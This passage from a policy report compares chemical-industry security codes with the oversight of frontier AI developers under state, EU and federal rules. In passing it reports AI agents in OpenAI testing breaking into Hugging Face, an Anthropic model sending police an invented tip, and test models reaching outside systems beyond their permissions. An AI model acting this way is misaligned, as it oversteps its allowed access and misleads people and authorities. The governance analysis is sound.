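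Companies can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security. These reasons are sound, but companies decide what to remove without prior approval. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An Attorney General could presumably demand that version in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

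### Incidents that nobody has to report

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer would have no duty under these laws to report a theft that hurt no one, unless the stolen model later caused a catastrophe. California uses a wider definition, which includes damage to property, to decide which safety staff qualify as protected whistleblowers.

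Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. The law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face does not appear to have come close to either threshold. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either from the break-in.

The break-in could qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. This last category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI could therefore reasonably have concluded that California's law did not require a report. The invented tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police fits the definition even less.

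A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares officials hundreds of trivial reports, but it prevents them from learning about near misses. A requirement to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would have covered the worst incidents of 2026 without including every minor error.

California relies partly on employees to reveal what companies don't report. Developers can't punish safety staff who disclose serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections are strong, but they help only if an employee knows about the problem and is willing to report it.

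### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. That month it sent developers binding requests for information about their security practices, according to Euractiv's *EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices* (August 2026). The Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer or gives misleading information. It can also run its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal.

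No fine or corrective order under the EU rules is known to have followed by December 2026. This isn't surprising, since the powers had begun only four months earlier, and it doesn't show whether the companies' answers were satisfactory. The requests still matter, because a developer that had published nothing about how it protects its weights would now have to tell a regulator.

California is not known to have penalised anyone under SB 53 either, although the law has been in force for nearly a year. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have reported nothing or officials have decided not to act. California must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of the reports in 2027. New York's first summary is due in January 2028, and Illinois's is due a year later.

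In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers, rather than an AI law, to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. This was the most forceful known order against a developer that year.

### Can Washington override the states?

Opponents of state AI regulation first sought a ten-year moratorium on it in Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order relies on lawsuits by the Department of Justice and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), and Illinois passed its own law the following spring.

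A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Congress would have to override it by statute, or a court would have to strike it down. Neither is known to have happened to the California, New York or Illinois laws by December 2026.

Supporters of a federal override argue that AI companies serve the whole country and shouldn't have to follow a different rule in each state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident in New York and Illinois but 15 days in California, and it must file separately in each state. Another objection is that a few large states can in effect set the rules for people who have no vote there. California applies similar reasoning in SB 53, which bars its cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

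Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead calls the three laws substantially harmonised and "a de facto national compliance standard". This seems closer to the truth for now, because the laws' thresholds and definitions are almost identical and a company could meet all three reporting deadlines by sending every report within 72 hours. The patchwork argument would be much stronger if other states chose different thresholds or required conflicting safeguards.

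Defenders of the state laws also argue that Congress has offered nothing to replace them. When California adopted SB 813, Senator McNerney said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. A federal law with equal or stricter duties would answer that objection, but one that only cancelled the state rules would leave developers in the United States bound by little more than their own promises.

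California and New York can let a company follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own. Even nonbinding federal guidance could qualify, but a company that chose to rely on it and failed to follow it would violate state law. Illinois lets a company follow a federal standard in place of the state's entire act, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the act's.

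## Do the gaps found in chemical security recur among AI developers?

Most of the gaps found in chemical security recur among AI developers. Both industries' promises have had few outside checks and weak penalties, and both industries need some protection that only a government can supply. The main exception is coverage, since the chemical industry's codes did not cover most of the dangerous sites, while the latest AI commitments cover the leading American developers. AI also brings problems that chemical plants never had, because a thief can copy a model without removing it and a model can act on its own.

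| Gap | Chemical security | AI developers | Size of the gap in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms outside the code | American Chemistry Council (ACC) members ran about 7 percent of sites under federal accident-prevention rules | All five American developers in the 2026 AI Safety Index signed the White House accord; the three Chinese ones and Mistral did not | Smaller |
| Promises nobody verifies | One visit from a verifier the company chose | No monitor for the 2023 promises; the accord's auditors report to the company's board | Same so far |
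| No penalty for breach | No member expelled for non-compliance by 2002 | None under the accord; fines under state and EU laws | Smaller where a law applies |
| Exemptions | Water plants, at least 1,600 of them with large chemical stocks | Mainly developers below the revenue or computing thresholds | Unknown |
| Dependence on self-reporting | Officials could overlook a site that filed no survey | Companies search their own records for incidents | Larger |
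| Loss of authority or staff | The mandate expired in 2023 and most federal advisers later left | A president can drop federal policy; state and EU laws would remain | Same for federal policy; unknown for staff |
| Measures only a government can supply | Checks against the terrorist watchlist | Staff vetting and intelligence about foreign spies | Same, perhaps larger |

### A dozen companies instead of thousands of sites

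In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) writes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. He estimates that a compulsory body of this kind would have perhaps a dozen members. By contrast, CFATS, the former federal chemical security mandate, covered more than 3,000 high-risk sites. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect the small number of developers to make close, tailored oversight easier.

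But each of those dozen companies has unusual political influence. Thomas would therefore add independent directors, strong whistleblower protections and a government agency willing to overrule the industry.

A single company outside the code also matters more in AI than in the chemical industry. A badly guarded chemical plant mainly endangers its neighbours, but people can use a dangerous model anywhere, much as a buyer can order DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. An American code or statute would have little power over a developer that neither works nor sells in the United States.

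Moritz von Knebel's case study *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, written partly to inform AI standards, suggests concentrating on the few most influential AI developers, whereas Responsible Care tried to bring in companies of every size. This advice makes sense as long as only a few companies can build the most dangerous models. Von Knebel adds that the strategy should change if the market becomes less concentrated.

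### What happened when officials checked self-reports

Mitch and colleagues found evidence from other industries that self-assessment can be unreliable. The US Department of Defense had let contractors vouch for their own cyber security, but auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found that the contractors had not consistently put the required measures in place. Health regulators also found widespread non-compliance once they began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves. These organisations had legal or contractual duties, so there is little reason to expect voluntary self-reports from AI developers to be more reliable.

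An outside check can fail too. Companies that handle payment cards have to scan their networks for weaknesses, but researchers found that some scanning tools missed known problems, so some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) rates developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability, on the grounds that they rely solely on self-reporting. That rating was slightly too harsh even then, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already given government testers access to their models. The White House accord has since added auditors, but the public may never see what they find.

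What developers publish about their own tests has a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes but AI companies are not answering* points out that developers publish tests of whether their models could help someone cause a pandemic, but typically give no such detail about chemical attacks. Publishing everything might help an attacker, so giving a regulator confidential access would probably be better.

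*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models while they are in use, and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. It concludes that self-regulation would block three of the mechanisms studied, because they need a trusted outsider to vouch for the results. But this conclusion follows partly from the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. The paper acknowledges that such schemes could score better.

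The developers now accept part of this criticism. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to examine frontier models before release.

### A theft that leaves nothing missing

An owner can discover the theft of a drum of chemicals by counting the drums, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. Even if it does, it can't be sure of recovering every copy. AI security therefore depends more on prevention than chemical security does, and a company's report that it has had no thefts is less informative.

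The state AI laws do little about this, since they don't require developers to report a theft of weights that has hurt nobody. Inspecting a company's defences before a theft would be more useful than requiring reports afterwards.

AI developers have a stronger commercial reason to prevent theft than many chemical companies. A leading model is one of its developer's most valuable assets, while a stolen drum of chemicals may be worth little to its owner. Because the developer keeps more of the benefit of good security, a smaller penalty could be enough under the earlier calculation.

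Mitch and colleagues accept that companies want to protect their intellectual property but doubt that this motive is enough to stop a capable foreign government. They also warn that a company in a race may see security as a delay, especially if it thinks its rivals are cutting corners.

### Penalties for broken promises

In both industries, voluntary codes shaped the laws that came later. Von Knebel explains that CFATS resembled the ACC's Security Code in its risk tiers and vulnerability assessments. The AI laws borrowed more directly. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how the requirements in California's and New York's laws, and in the EU's code of practice, were based on the safety frameworks that developers were already writing.

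*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for the most advanced models, but could build the infrastructure that formal regulation would need. The chemical mandate went further than the American AI laws because DHS could reject a site's security plan. The AI laws mostly punish a company for breaking its own framework, however weak.

Lawsuits could also give voluntary promises some force. Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers adopt a safeguard, a court might expect it even of a company that never promised it.

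Liability works less well for the largest disasters. Thomas argues that developers will discount the risk of a catastrophe because they couldn't pay for the damage anyway. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so even the certainty of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) takes a more hopeful view, based on a mathematical model of companies racing to develop AI. In the model, punishing every company that takes risks can produce bad results for society. Letting companies choose whether to make a binding promise, and punishing those that break it, works better. Either other companies or an institution can impose the punishment, but someone has to be able to detect the broken promise.

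Mitch and colleagues sketch a law with much larger penalties than the state laws allow. Fines for the worst security failures would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem. They suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent.

### Exemptions, lost authority and shrinking staff

GAO could estimate how many exempt water plants held large chemical stocks because the plants had reported those stocks under another law. There is no known comparable count of developers that have a powerful model but too little revenue for the full state duties to apply. The gap may be tiny today, since few companies can afford to train such models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and US states still disagree about key definitions and scope, so a future federal law could leave out a different group.

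Federal AI policy can disappear more easily than CFATS did, because much of it rests on executive orders. President Biden's AI order is already gone, though Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments he secured from companies survived it. The ACC's code also outlived CFATS. But the survival of the commitments and the code is weak evidence that companies still follow them.

The federal government can also act without an AI law. Axios reports that officials improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026 because they feared cyber attacks, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Improvising makes the threat of government action more credible, but gives companies little idea of how to avoid it.

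A law can also stay in force while its enforcement weakens. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of federal health-data investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point was only 60, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. It is too early to know whether this will happen to AI regulators.

### Help that only a government can give

Chemical companies couldn't check their workers against the terrorist watchlist after CFATS expired. AI developers have much the same problem checking their employees for spies. Mitch and colleagues recommend that the government help vet these employees, share intelligence about threats, and have specialists from agencies such as the National Security Agency test the developers' defences. These measures could support a voluntary code as well as a statute.

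Too many requests for voluntary vetting would be less of a worry with a dozen AI developers than with chemical sites, but DHS's concerns about privacy and mistaken matches would still apply.

More government contact doesn't always help. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that official threat information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. They suggest a single point of contact, possibly CISA, though the agency has recently lost staff and may not be able to take on the work.

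### Hazards that companies discover by testing

DHS could list dangerous chemicals in advance because scientists already knew their effects, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its latest model could help someone develop biological weapons.

One commenter on the forum post *Seeking paid case studies on standards* sees a serious limit on what other industries can teach AI developers. In some of those industries, the commenter argues, nearly everyone agrees on what counts as safe, but nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. If so, even an honest and well-paid auditor might not know what to look for.

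The objection is stronger for safety than for security. Protecting model weights relies partly on familiar computer security, such as controlling who has access. But when Mitch and colleagues compared 126 recommended security measures with existing standards, they found several that no explicit standard covered.

Fast change makes the problem worse for both codes and statutes, and AI models change within months. An ACC official told an interviewer that a programme like Responsible Care needs re-evaluating every five to seven years, and admitted that the ACC had let it become outdated in the late 1990s. According to von Knebel, laws required about 13 percent of the programme's content in its early years but about 75 percent by 2000. By then, the code mostly repeated the law it was meant to go beyond. The federal mandate also became outdated, since DHS did not update its CFATS cyber security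 guidance for more than a decade.

Von Knebel thinks AI standards could start fairly weak, because Responsible Care grew stricter over time, but he warns that weak standards can create a false sense of security. His warning deserves more weight, because Responsible Care took 17 years to require outside certification in the United States, and even then there was no clear benefit.

### A hazard that can act

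CFATS inspectors worried about intruders and disloyal employees because chemicals can leak but can't try to escape. An AI developer also has to contain the model itself. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached outside systems. Such an incident can happen even if a company vets all its staff and keeps every thief out, and codes and laws that concentrate on released products are particularly likely to miss it.

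But these incidents leave evidence, which attacks on chemical plants are too rare to provide. A developer can search its records for cases where a model exceeded its permissions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that researchers have studied incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation as a model for reporting AI accidents and near misses. For that to work, companies would have to share minor incidents too, which the state laws don't require.

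### Nuclear power or stockbroking?

Some researchers prefer nuclear power as a model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the US nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. It credits INPO, the industry's safety body, and its link to insurance premiums, but also the regulator's power to revoke a licence. It reports that INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

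Like nuclear utilities, AI developers are few and closely watched. But they have no equivalent of the regular expert inspections run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and no federal regulator can withdraw a licence to train models. They also compete for customers and investors, so they have more reason than utilities to keep what they learn to themselves.

The review of nuclear analogies found that writers on domestic safety regulation were quite optimistic about adapting proven methods to AI. One proposal would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below a set level. This would shift the burden of proof onto developers, but it needs a way to measure the risk, which the forum commenter says is missing.

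Thomas is sceptical of the insurance part of the analogy. Private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. Cyber insurers struggled for decades to make their customers safer because information about digital risks is private and quickly goes out of date. He prefers the system for American stockbrokers, who must all join an industry body, FINRA. It writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

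An AI version would let companies contribute their expertise but would not let them leave when the rules became inconvenient. Minor rules could take effect at once, and the government could reverse them within a certain period, so the rules could keep up with new models. The risk is that a dozen powerful companies would write lenient rules. Thomas replies that any regulator faces this risk and that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying. His proposal would need an act of Congress, so it is an argument for a statutory mandate that uses an industry body.

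Mitch and colleagues also rate government-enforced standards highest for security and self-regulation lowest, but they expect government enforcement to burden companies most. These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements. The researchers found too little public data on the security of regulated companies to determine which kind of regime works best.
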